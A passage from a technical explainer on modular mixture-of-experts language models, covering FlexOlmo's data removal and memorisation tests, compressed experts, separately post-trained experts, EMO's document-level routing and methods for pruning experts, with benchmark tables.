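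This distinction matters for withholding a hazardous capability. Exact removal covers the documents that an owner assigned to the expert, but not similar material in the public text or in another owner's data, or an ability that the model can piece together from both. Exact removal of the data is what matters to a copyright holder who wants their documents taken out, but a developer who wants the model to be unable to answer questions about pathogens still has to test whether it can.

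### Whether shared weights reveal the data

An owner who contributes an expert keeps the documents but shares weights trained on them, and language models can sometimes reproduce their training text. Shi and colleagues tested for this on 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and sampled ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original, measured by the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other.

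The extraction attack recovered 0.7% of the mathematics documents from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, compared with 1.6% from a dense model trained on the mathematics data. It also recovered 0.1% from the public model, which had not trained on that data, apparently because some documents' openings have an obvious continuation. To check that the attack worked, the team ran it on a model trained 100 times on a small dataset and extracted 60%.

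A rate of 0.7% is low, but it still amounts to about 70 of the 10,000 documents. That may be acceptable to a publisher but not to a hospital. The test also counts only near-verbatim copying, so a model that revealed a patient's diagnosis in different words would pass it.

Shi and colleagues think the mathematics figures are probably an upper bound, because the expert was trained on this unusually small dataset three times. However, they list the Reddit dataset at 9.9 billion tokens, half the size of the mathematics one. Training on it for 50 billion tokens would mean about five passes, so the Reddit expert may have memorised more. For private or sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which formally guarantees a limit on how much any one training example can affect the weights.

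### Smaller experts

Each FlexOlmo expert adds a full set of feedforward blocks, about 4.3 billion parameters, so the model grows quickly as more owners join. This became a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open models for Danish. Hospitals, universities and public bodies hold much of the text the project needs and often can't share it. The project wants users to download only the parts they need for their languages and subjects, then run the combined model on their own hardware, according to *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a blog post from Ai2, which developed FlexOlmo.

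Researchers connected with the project developed a smaller version, which Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues describe in *FlexMoRE* (2026). They store only the difference between each expert's weights and the public expert's, in compressed form:

$$W_i \approx W_0 + B_i A_i$$

W₀ is a weight matrix of the public expert, W_i is the matching matrix of expert i, and B_i and A_i are thin matrices whose product approximates W_i − W₀. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, sets the size of the expert. The compression uses only the public expert and expert i, so it doesn't mix data from different owners, and deleting B_i and A_i should still remove owner i's data exactly.

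With four active experts, the compressed model averaged 47.2 on six groups of general benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for the same experts at full size. It has 10.75 billion total parameters instead of 33.27 billion. Both versions leave out the educational text expert, which is not publicly available. Pirchert and colleagues chose each expert's rank using one of the six benchmark groups, which may have contributed slightly to the advantage.

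The best version used a rank of 2,048 for the mathematics expert, the largest that still saves space, and a rank of 1 for the news expert, which makes that expert 99.96% smaller. None of the benchmarks tests news writing, so this result shows only that the news expert adds very little to scores on general exams. It doesn't show that a rank of 1 preserves what the expert learned about news.

Pirchert and colleagues also found that the original model did worse when they ran all seven full-size experts for every token. Its average fell to 41.3, whereas the compressed version stayed at 47.1. Shi and colleagues had reported that performance on MMLU levels off after four active experts, but in the newer test it fell from 55.2 with four to 51.0 with seven. Full-size experts may interfere with each other when the router can't leave any out, and compression may remove some of the differences that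 cause the interference.

### Separate post-training

FlexOlmo's experts learn only from pretraining, so they don't learn to follow instructions, use tools or refuse harmful requests. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, using a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started with a post-trained 7-billion-parameter assistant and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

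As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen anchor expert, which here holds the original assistant's feedforward blocks. The mathematics and code experts train first on a large body of text about their subject, then on example answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts train only on example answers.

Freezing all the shared weights, as FlexOlmo does, failed at this point. Tool use requires new special tokens, which the model can't learn while its input and output layers are frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with those layers frozen, about the same as without any tool-use training, and 46.4 with them unfrozen. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the team unfroze the shared layers, including attention. The team therefore unfreezes more of the shared weights at each stage.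 When joining the experts, they average the experts' versions of those weights, then train the router on 5% of the example answers from all the subjects.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Continued post-training on the new data | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
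| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining, including the large text stage | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

The average also covers knowledge, reasoning and chat. BAR came within 1.4 points of the most thorough retraining, which was ahead mainly because of code. Branch-Train-MiX did better here than in the FlexOlmo comparison. It beat BAR on mathematics and tool use but did worse on code and general knowledge.

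BAR's practical advantage is that developers can update one expert without retraining the others. When Morrison and colleagues replaced only the code expert with a better one, the code score rose by 16.5 points, chat rose by 1.9 points, and every other score changed by half a point or less. Retraining the whole model would have meant processing the data for every subject again. If a developer adds ten subjects one at a time, retraining after each addition processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 subjects' worth of data, whereas BAR trains ten experts.

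The experts are less self-contained than this suggests. When the joined model ran only two of its five experts per token, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 23.4. The mathematics expert and the anchor had scored 55.8 as a two-expert model, so two experts are enough if they are the right ones, but the joined model's router apparently often fails to pick them. With four experts running, the joined model scored 55.1.

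BAR also loses exact removal. The averaged attention weights include what the mathematics and code experts learned during reinforcement learning, and the router has trained on examples from every subject. Deleting the mathematics expert leaves those weights and the router unchanged. Morrison and colleagues do not promise that deletion removes the data. A developer who kept the separately trained models could average the shared weights again without the mathematics model and retrain the router, which would take much less compute than starting over.

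The safety score also depended heavily on the safety expert. A version with the other three new experts scored 74.9 on safety, and adding the safety expert raised the score to 94.0. The team rebuilt the model at each step, so this doesn't quite test dropping the expert from a finished model. Still, the result suggests that refusals are easier to update, but also easier to lose, when they are put in a separate module.

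### Adding experts to a finished MoE

BAR and FlexOlmo both start from a dense model, whereas most large open models are already MoEs. *Nexus* (2025) reports a relative gain of 18.8% from extending an MoE to a new domain with one new expert and limited fine-tuning data. Like FlexOlmo, it initializes the router from embeddings of each expert's training data. *LEGO* proposes adding experts to a pretrained MoE, steering text from the new domain towards them during training, and keeping the existing experts close to their earlier weights. If those weights move at all, deleting the new experts won't exactly restore the old model, so a developer who wants to be able to restore it would need to keep a copy.

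In FlexOlmo and BAR, someone has to decide what each expert is for before training it. Ai2 acknowledges this as a limitation of FlexOlmo, whose modules can only be as good as the categories people choose in advance. If the virology papers went into an expert for all academic writing, a developer who later wants to withhold virology can't drop that expert without also dropping the other academic subjects it covers.

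## Training one model so that its experts group by subject

EMO, which researchers at Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley released in May 2026, does not require anyone to choose the subjects in advance. Wang and colleagues trained it as a single model on unsorted text, with document boundaries as the only extra information. They assume that tokens in the same document usually share a subject. If those tokens must all use the same limited set of experts, documents on similar subjects may come to use similar sets, and a developer could later keep one set and drop the rest.

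### Choosing a pool for each document

In ordinary routing, each token picks its k experts from all the experts in the layer. EMO's training first narrows the choice for the whole document:

1. The router scores every expert for every token and turns the scores into probabilities, as usual.
2. The layer averages these probabilities over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. These experts are the document's pool, P.
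3. For each token, the layer sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
4. Each token runs the k experts with the highest rescaled probabilities.

In symbols, with p_t(i) as the router's probability for expert i at token t:

$$P = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right), \qquad \hat p_t(i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in P} p_t(j)} & \text{if } i \in P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

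$$y(x_t) = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(\hat p_t)} \hat p_t(i)\,E_i(x_t) + E_{\text{shared}}(x_t)$$

The last term is the output of a shared expert, which stands outside the pool.

Suppose a medical note has three tokens and the layer has five routed experts. The pool holds three of those experts, and each token uses two.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Ordinary choice | Choice within the pool |
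|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| dose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 | | |

Experts 1, 2 and 3 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. The medical words still go to the same experts, but "the" can no longer go to expert 4, the expert with the highest probability for that word. The word's probabilities for the three pool experts sum to 0.55. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.18, 0.55 and 0.27, so experts 2 and 3 run.

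In an ordinary MoE, expert 4 would receive "the" from every kind of document and could become a specialist in articles, which would make it necessary for every subject. Under EMO's rule, experts 2 and 3 have to learn to handle "the" in medical text. A pool of experts that has to process whole documents by itself should learn most of what is needed to process them, including grammar.

The pool size d controls how strong this pressure is. If d equals k, all the document's tokens use the same experts. If d equals the total number of routed experts, the rule has no effect and the model trains like any other MoE.

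The rule doesn't require two medical documents to use the same pool. They probably converge because the router gives similar tokens similar scores, and because experts already trained on medical text predict it better, which leads the router to score them even higher.

The average in step 2 covers the whole document, including text that comes after the token being processed. When the model is generating text, it has no finished document to average over, so the router chooses among whichever experts are loaded and relies on the patterns it learned in training. Wang and colleagues found that the first token of each document has a routing pattern of its own. By the second token, the model has usually switched to another pattern, which often lasts for the rest of the document.

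### Balancing the load across many documents

EMO still needs a load-balancing loss to stop the router from neglecting some experts, but the usual version works against the pools. Suppose a document spreads its tokens evenly over a pool of 32 experts in a layer of 128, and the router gives the other experts no probability. Each pool expert then has a 1/32 share of the work, and the loss from the first section is

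$$128 \times 32 \times \frac{1}{32} \times \frac{1}{32} = 4$$

The minimum is 1, so the loss penalises the document for staying inside its pool. If the loss is instead calculated over four such documents together, and their pools don't overlap, each expert has a 1/128 share and the loss falls to 1, so the documents can keep their separate pools without penalty.

Developers often compute this loss on a micro-batch, the few documents that one processor handles at a time, because this reduces communication between processors. Wang and colleagues found that this local version made EMO's training unstable, with spikes in the gradients that determine each weight update. They instead totaled each expert's use across all the processors, a method they took from Qwen3. In Ai2's announcement, they explain that the pool rule then keeps each document to a few experts, while load balancing makes sure that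 different documents together use all of them.

### Why the pool size varies

The team first tried a fixed pool of 32 experts, then drew the pool size, d, uniformly at random from 8 to the full set for each document. The table gives MMLU scores for models trained on 130 billion tokens, with different numbers of experts kept and no fine-tuning.

| Pool size in training | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
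|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32, no shared expert | 30.2 | 35.3 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| Always 32, one shared expert | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random, one shared expert | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

When the pool size was fixed during training, the model worked best at that size. Adding the other 96 experts lowered its score by 3 points, so it would have been a poor general-purpose model. Training with random pool sizes raised the full model's score from 33.6 to 38.1 and also improved the smallest subsets.

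Wang and colleagues also credit the shared expert with improving performance, but the evidence for this is weaker. Adding the shared expert raised the full model's score by 1.7 points but slightly lowered every subset's score. After fine-tuning, the versions with and without it scored within half a point of each other at every size.

### What the constraint costs the full model

The main version of EMO has 14 billion total and 1 billion active parameters. Each layer has 128 experts, including the shared one, and runs eight for each token. The team trained it on 1 trillion tokens from OLMoE's pretraining data, then on another 50 billion while gradually shrinking the weight updates. They also trained an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same data, so the two models differ only in their training objectives.

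In the table below, MC9 is the average score on nine multiple-choice tests, and Gen5 is the average score on five tests that require a written answer. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Training tokens | MC9 | Gen5 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 5 trillion | 63.5 | 57.6 | 42.8 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary MoE | 1 trillion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
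| EMO | 1 trillion | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Dense model | 130 billion | 54.1 | 41.5 | 33.0 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary MoE | 130 billion | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO | 130 billion | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

The ordinary MoE is a strong baseline. It beat OLMoE on four of the five measures with a fifth as much training data, which the team attributes to improvements in the architecture.

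Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching this baseline, which is slightly generous. In both the long and the short training runs, EMO was behind on four of the five measures and ahead only on MMLU. The gap on Gen5 was 1.8 points in both runs, and because Gen5 has nearly 40,000 questions, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The pool rule probably lowers scores slightly. On GSM8K, EMO scored 12.0 against the baseline's 13.9, a relative drop of 14%, though both models do poorly on this test.

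### Keeping a quarter or an eighth of the experts

To test subsets of experts, the team sorted MMLU into 16 subject areas and MMLU-Pro into 13. For each area, they ranked the experts by how much the router used them on example questions and kept only the top ones in each layer. They did the same for GSM8K. Each cell shows the score before and after fine-tuning on the same examples.

| Test and model | All 128 | 64 kept | 32 kept | 16 kept | 8 kept |
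|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ordinary MoE | 42.4 / 43.0 | 39.4 / 40.5 | 30.8 / 34.2 | 24.6 / 26.8 | 22.7 / 25.2 |
| MMLU, EMO | 42.8 / 43.6 | 42.5 / 43.3 | 41.4 / 41.7 | 39.9 / 40.1 | 36.1 / 37.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, ordinary MoE | 19.3 / 21.1 | 16.8 / 18.9 | 13.2 / 15.0 | 9.5 / 10.6 | 9.9 / 10.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, EMO | 18.5 / 20.4 | 18.2 / 20.0 | 17.6 / 19.5 | 16.6 / 17.5 | 14.7 / 15.6 |
| GSM8K, ordinary MoE | 13.9 / 29.3 | 4.9 / 26.3 | 2.4 / 22.4 | 2.3 / 16.4 | 2.9 / 4.5 |
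| GSM8K, EMO | 12.0 / 27.8 | 11.0 / 27.1 | 11.7 / 27.5 | 12.2 / 28.3 | 6.9 / 23.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that EMO loses about 1 point with 25% of its experts and 3 points with 12.5%, while the ordinary MoE loses about 10 and 15 points. The losses vary by test. On MMLU before fine-tuning, EMO lost 1.4 and 2.9 points, while the ordinary MoE lost 11.6 and 17.8.

Guessing alone scores about 25 on MMLU, so these losses are larger than they look. The full EMO model scored 17.8 points above that level. It lost 8% of this margin with a quarter of the experts and 16% with an eighth. The ordinary MoE lost two thirds of its margin with a quarter of the experts, and with an eighth it did no better than guessing.

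Fine-tuning removes much of the difference between an ordinary MoE and EMO when a developer drops fewer experts. With half the experts, the fine-tuned ordinary MoE scored 26.3 on GSM8K, compared with 27.1 for EMO. EMO's training matters most when a developer drops three quarters of the experts or more.

GSM8K is the only one of the three tests in which the models write their answers. On the multiple-choice tests, the team compared the probabilities each model gave the listed options, which is less demanding for a model with experts removed. When cut to eight experts, the ordinary MoE answered some GSM8K problems with long strings of repeated numbers. EMO with eight experts still wrote readable sentences, but it could fail to answer the question asked. When asked what someone pays in a year for four $15 car washes a month, it multiplied 4 by 15 and answered $60. With 32 experts, EMO gave the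 correct answer of $720, while the ordinary MoE answered $60.

In a control experiment, the team kept randomly chosen experts instead of the most relevant ones, and EMO's performance quickly fell towards the level of guessing as the subset shrank. This suggests that random pool sizes did not simply teach EMO to cope with missing experts, regardless of which ones were missing.

Results on MMLU's catch-all "other" category suggest the same. In the models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's score on it fell from 52.2 with all experts to 39.8 with 32 and 29.8 with eight. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, since a mixture of subjects needs experts from many groups. They left the category out of the averages above because it is not a specific subject, but it may be a more realistic test than those averages for someone whose users ask about everything.

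### Subsets compared with small models

A developer with limited memory could also train a small model from the start. The team compared the two options at 130 billion training tokens, with scores again before and after fine-tuning:

| Model served | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO, 32 experts kept | 37.0 / 38.5 | 15.2 / 16.3 | 3.5 / 14.3 |
| Ordinary MoE built with 32 experts | 35.9 / 37.1 | 13.5 / 14.7 | 3.4 / 15.5 |
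| EMO, 8 experts kept | 33.7 / 34.5 | 13.0 / 14.1 | 4.9 / 13.3 |
| Dense model of the same size as 8 experts | 33.0 / 33.2 | 12.2 / 12.7 | 2.7 / 7.6 |

EMO's subsets scored higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was GSM8K after fine-tuning, where the small MoE scored 15.5 and the 32-expert subset 14.3. All these models use about the same number of active parameters, so EMO's advantage does not come from more computation per token.

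The small models also have the advantage that each covers all subjects, while EMO's MMLU score comes from 16 subsets, one per subject area. On the "other" category, where one subset has to cover a mixture of subjects, the small MoE scored 50.1 and EMO's 32-expert subset only 39.8. EMO is therefore the better choice for someone who needs several specialists, but not for someone who needs one small model for everything.

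### Why keeping a subject is easier than removing it

The subset tests show that 32 experts are enough to answer questions on a subject. To withhold that subject, a developer would need the other 96 experts to be unable to answer those questions, which the tests don't establish. Those 96 experts might also contain a lot of medical knowledge, even though the router usually selects the 32 for medical text.

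Subjects also have to share experts. If each of 16 subject areas keeps a subset of 32 of the 128 experts, each expert belongs to four subsets on average. Deleting the medical subset would then also remove experts that other subjects use. Wang and colleagues suggest disabling groups of experts to control content, but their subset experiments measure how well the kept experts do on their own subject.

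### What the experts group by

To see what EMO's routing reflects, the team recorded the router's probabilities for the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents. They grouped tokens with similar probabilities into 32 clusters and had Claude Code give each cluster a short label.

The ordinary MoE's larger clusters included word fragments (6.0% of tokens), prepositions (5.1%) and forms of "to be" (3.8%). EMO's larger clusters included film, music, television and book reviews (5.1%), health and medicine (4.1%), and US politics and elections (3.2%). In a passage about muscles shaking during abdominal exercises, nearly every token fell in EMO's health cluster. The ordinary MoE's most common cluster for the same passage was the one for words like "the" and "your".

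EMO and the ordinary MoE differ in degree. EMO also had clusters for the ends of sentences and paragraphs and for forum timestamps, and the ordinary MoE had one for source code. The clusters group tokens rather than experts, so a cluster labelled "health" doesn't identify a set of experts that handles only health.

A second analysis needed no labels from a language model because it used 20 million web documents that an existing dataset sorts into 24 topics. The team averaged the router's probabilities over each topic and compared topics by cosine similarity, which here is 1 when two topics use the experts in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. In the ordinary MoE, most pairs of topics scored above 0.6. In EMO, most scored below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related topics scored higher than unrelated ones.

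Early layers showed little separation by topic in either model, possibly because a model needs several layers of context before it can tell what a text is about. Developers may therefore need to treat early layers differently. Wang and colleagues propose studying methods that encourage modularity layer by layer.

Other work on ordinary MoEs partly supports this picture. Lasy and colleagues compared expert use across the parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text from different sources. Most experts received text from each source at roughly the rate at which it occurs overall, or less. An expert that specialised in one source would have received many times its normal share of that source's tokens.

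However, *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a sharp separation between the experts used for prose and those used for code in a larger model with 35 billion parameters. The 64 experts that each layer used most on Wikipedia text overlapped by only 16% with the 64 it used most on code, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The two findings may be compatible, because code and prose contain very different tokens. Experts that specialise in symbols and word types would separate code from prose but might not separate medicine from law.

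Separate preferences also did not make half of that model's experts dispensable. On code, the most-used half of the experts in each layer received only 81% of the router's total weight, so dropping the other half would force the router to redirect the remaining 19%.

### Why ModuleFormer's objective fell short

ModuleFormer also aimed to produce useful subsets without labels. Wang and colleagues think it fell short because of its training objective, which maximises the mutual information between tokens and experts. This is a measure of how much a token's identity and context reveal about which expert will process it:

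$$I(E;X) = H(E) - H(E \mid X)$$

H(E) is high when the model as a whole uses its experts evenly. H(E | X) is low when the router strongly favours particular experts for each token.

A model can satisfy both conditions without separating any subjects. For example, four experts could specialise in nouns, verbs, prepositions and numbers, with an equal number of tokens of each kind. The experts would be used equally and every choice would be certain, so the mutual information would be at its maximum. But medical and legal documents would both use all four experts. EMO's rule would penalise this arrangement whenever a document's pool held fewer than four experts, because some of the document's tokens could not go to the expert that specialises in them.

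This reasoning fits the grammatical clusters in the ordinary MoE. The direct evidence against ModuleFormer comes from the team's own attempt to reproduce it, though they note that its sharp decline with small subsets of experts agrees with what Shen and colleagues reported.

### Changing a model after most of its training

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the team also tested whether an existing one could become modular late in its training. They trained an ordinary MoE on 1 trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during the final 50 billion tokens, about 5% of the total. The MMLU scores below are without fine-tuning.

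| Training | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 22.7 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| Pool rule in the last 5% | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.8 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Pool rule throughout (EMO) | 36.1 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 42.8 |

The late version's results are more encouraging than Wang and colleagues suggest when they say only that it shows "signs of modularity". With 32 experts kept, it closed three quarters of the gap between the ordinary MoE and EMO. On GSM8K it scored 11.3 with 32 experts, close to EMO's 11.7 and far above the ordinary MoE's 2.4. The full model's MMLU score barely changed. If this holds for larger models, a developer could make an existing MoE much easier to cut down without repeating most of its pretraining.

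The last experiment tested whether part of the model could be improved separately, as BAR allows. The team fine-tuned a 32-expert subset of EMO on its own, then replaced the original experts in the full model with the fine-tuned ones. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the fine-tuned subset alone. One likely reason is that the full model's router could still send tokens to the 96 unchanged experts. Wang and colleagues call this test preliminary and give no figures for its effect on other subjects.

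### Scale and later work

EMO is small by current standards (Kimi K2 has about 75 times as many total parameters), and larger models may divide their knowledge among experts differently. EMO is also a pretrained base model, so its results don't show whether a subset of an assistant's experts would still follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues released the model, the ordinary MoE baseline and the training code, so other researchers can repeat the tests. No independent replication appears to have been published. The general approach has some separate support. Salomone and colleagues, who found little modularity in Command A+, cite work by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2026) that shows clean modularity in models trained to have it.

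Several other methods from 2026 also make related tokens share experts, mostly for different purposes. *dMoE* (2026) applies a similar two-step choice to diffusion language models, which fill in a block of tokens together over several passes. It adds up the router's scores over a block, selects a pool of experts, and lets each token choose from that pool. The pool's size depends on how concentrated the scores are, rather than being drawn at random. *dMoE* aims to reduce the number of different experts needed by each block, which is usually much shorter than a document.

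*Sticky Routing* (2026) adds a training penalty when the router's probabilities change from one token to the next. This should reduce how often a device with little memory has to swap experts in and out. But the penalty only compares neighbouring tokens, so a long document can still shift gradually through many experts, whereas EMO's pool limits the experts available to the whole document.

*Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the router more information about the surrounding text. In its evaluation, groups of tokens with similar meanings predict the router's top-ranked expert better than they would if the experts were shuffled. This is evidence that meaning influences routing, but only removing experts can show whether a subset would work without the rest.

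## Choosing which experts to keep for a task or a prompt

EMO performed badly when Wang and colleagues kept random experts, so even a model with modular experts needs a good way to choose among them. Methods differ in who or what chooses the experts, what evidence the choice is based on, and how long it lasts.

| Who or what chooses | Evidence | How long the choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sample text for the intended uses | Until the next release |
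| User running an open model | Examples of their own work | As long as the task stays the same |
| Program that reads the prompt | The prompt and any standing instructions | One reply or one session |
| Controller inside each layer | The text so far | Until the controller replaces the set |
| Ordinary router | The current token's vector | One token |

A developer who wants to withhold a capability has to exclude the relevant experts according to who the user is. A program that picks experts to suit the prompt would load the virology experts for anyone who asks about viruses.

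"Dynamic pruning", as *EAC-MoE* (2025) uses the term, means skipping experts for individual tokens, whereas static pruning removes them before the model runs. Skipping is a form of active-expert reduction, and it lowers performance only slightly. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that running about two thirds of the chosen experts preserves 98.8% of performance on average. However, every expert still has to be available, so this result gives little indication of which ones a developer can drop.

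### Scoring experts on sample text

Most selection methods run the full model on sample text, called calibration data, score every expert, and keep the highest-scoring ones in each layer. They differ mainly in how they score the experts.

The simplest score is the one that Wang and colleagues used for EMO's main results, an expert's average routing probability over the T tokens of the sample. EMO's training picks each document's pool by the same average. It ignores what the expert does once it runs, although an expert with a large weight and a tiny output contributes little. EASY-EP, a method from Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, therefore multiplies the weight g by the length of the output vector:

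$$I_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\, g_t(i)\,\lVert E_i(x_t)\rVert, \qquad s_t = 1 - \cos(x_t,\; x_t + y_t)$$

Here g_t(i) is zero when expert i doesn't run, and y_t is the combined output of the routed experts. The factor s_t is large when that output changes the direction of the token's vector, so tokens that the layer hardly alters get little weight.

REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) present in *REAP the Experts*, uses the same product but averages it over X_i, the tokens on which expert i runs:

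$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

Suppose a developer scores three experts on 100 tokens, and each expert's weight and output length stay the same every time it runs. For simplicity, assume that an expert's weight counts as zero in the first score on tokens where it doesn't run, and that EASY-EP's s_t is 1 for every token.

| Expert | Tokens it runs on | Weight | Output length | Average weight | EASY-EP | REAP |
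|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.16 | 80 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.025 | 20 | 4 |

If only one expert can be kept, each of the three rules selects a different one. Average weight selects A, which runs most often. EASY-EP selects B, which contributes most in total, and REAP selects C, which contributes most each time it runs. The token factor can change which expert EASY-EP selects. If s_t is 0.5 on C's five tokens and 0.1 on all the tokens that A and B process, the EASY-EP scores for A, B and C become 6, 8 and 10, so it selects C instead.

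Lasby and colleagues average over active tokens to protect specialists that run rarely but matter when they do. But C's score then depends on only five tokens, and keeping C instead of A affects the 60 tokens that used A.

None of these scores measures whether the remaining experts could make up for a missing one. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the problem with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are single numbers. If the outputs are 8, 3 and 10, their average is 7. Deleting the first expert moves the average by only 0.5, while deleting the second, which has the smallest output, moves it by 2. If the third output is −10 instead, deleting the second expert changes the average least. The sizes of the outputs and their weights are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them alone can choose the best expert to delete in both.

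RAZOR instead calculates how far the layer's output y would move if expert i disappeared and the router promoted the next expert, r, in its place:

$$\delta_i(x) = \frac{\lVert w_i\,(E_i(x) - y) - w_r\,(E_r(x) - y)\rVert}{1 - w_i + w_r}$$

The weights w are rescaled to sum to one over the originally chosen experts. An expert's score is the root mean square of δ over the tokens that use it, so tokens where losing it hurts most count for more. The formula is exact for deleting one expert from one layer. When a developer deletes half the experts in every layer, the combined effect isn't the sum of the separate effects, and each layer receives altered vectors from the layers before it.

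Even so, RAZOR did better than REAP on both models where Song and Zheng compared them. With half the experts removed, GLM-4.7-Flash's average on nine tasks fell from 44.8 to 40.1 with RAZOR and to 34.5 with REAP. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's fell from 61.6 to 58.7 with RAZOR and to 55.7 with REAP. RAZOR also replaces REAP's ordinary mean with a root mean square, so the new damage formula may not account for the whole gain.

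### Selection in EMO and in an ordinary model

Wang and colleagues compared average routing probability with EASY-EP as ways to choose experts in EMO and in their ordinary MoE. For the ordinary model, EASY-EP was consistently better while the subsets were fairly large, but performance still dropped sharply as the subsets shrank. For EMO, the two methods gave similar results even with small subsets, so average routing probability, the simpler score, is enough to choose its experts.

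EMO also needs very little calibration data. One example prompt per subject worked about as well as the full validation set, though each prompt normally included five worked questions for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. Without the worked questions, performance declined somewhat with fewer examples, but the loss was still modest with five examples. On GSM8K, smaller samples gave better subsets, possibly because averaging over many examples blurs the differences between experts.

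DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary MoE with 256 experts per layer, needs slightly more examples to choose which experts to keep. Dong and colleagues found that five coding examples identified over 90% of the experts that a larger sample would select, and 25 identified 99%. With only one example, the chosen subset was too specific to that example and performed worse.

### What pruning achieves on ordinary models

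Dong and colleagues chose a separate subset of DeepSeek-R1's experts for each subject, using 25 examples from that subject that included the model's own answers. With half its experts, the model averaged 66.6 on eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model. Keeping the experts that run most often instead gave an average of only 31.6.

With a quarter of the experts, the average fell to 45.2, and the losses varied widely between tests. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell only from 77.1 to 72.8, but the score on US medical licensing questions fell from 92.7 to 26.6. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't reason at length before answering, lost much less. Its average fell from 54.1 with all its experts to 49.2 with a quarter of them.

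DeepSeek-V3 kept 91% of its average score without being trained for modularity. This complicates the conclusion Wang and colleagues draw from their comparison, that modularity has to be learned in training and can't be recovered by choosing experts well. But DeepSeek-V3 is also far larger than EMO, and larger models may have more experts to spare on any one subject.

REAP's results are similarly good on the subject used for calibration and weaker elsewhere. The table shows accuracy in percent.

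| Model and test | Full | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, code | 55.8 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiple choice | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Kimi K2, code | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K2, tool use | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2, multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Lasby and colleagues accurately describe Kimi K2 and a large Qwen coding model as nearly lossless on code generation after half their experts are removed. But Kimi K2's score on multi-turn tool use, one part of the tool-use average, fell from 35.5 to 16.4, a drop that a developer who tested only code would miss.

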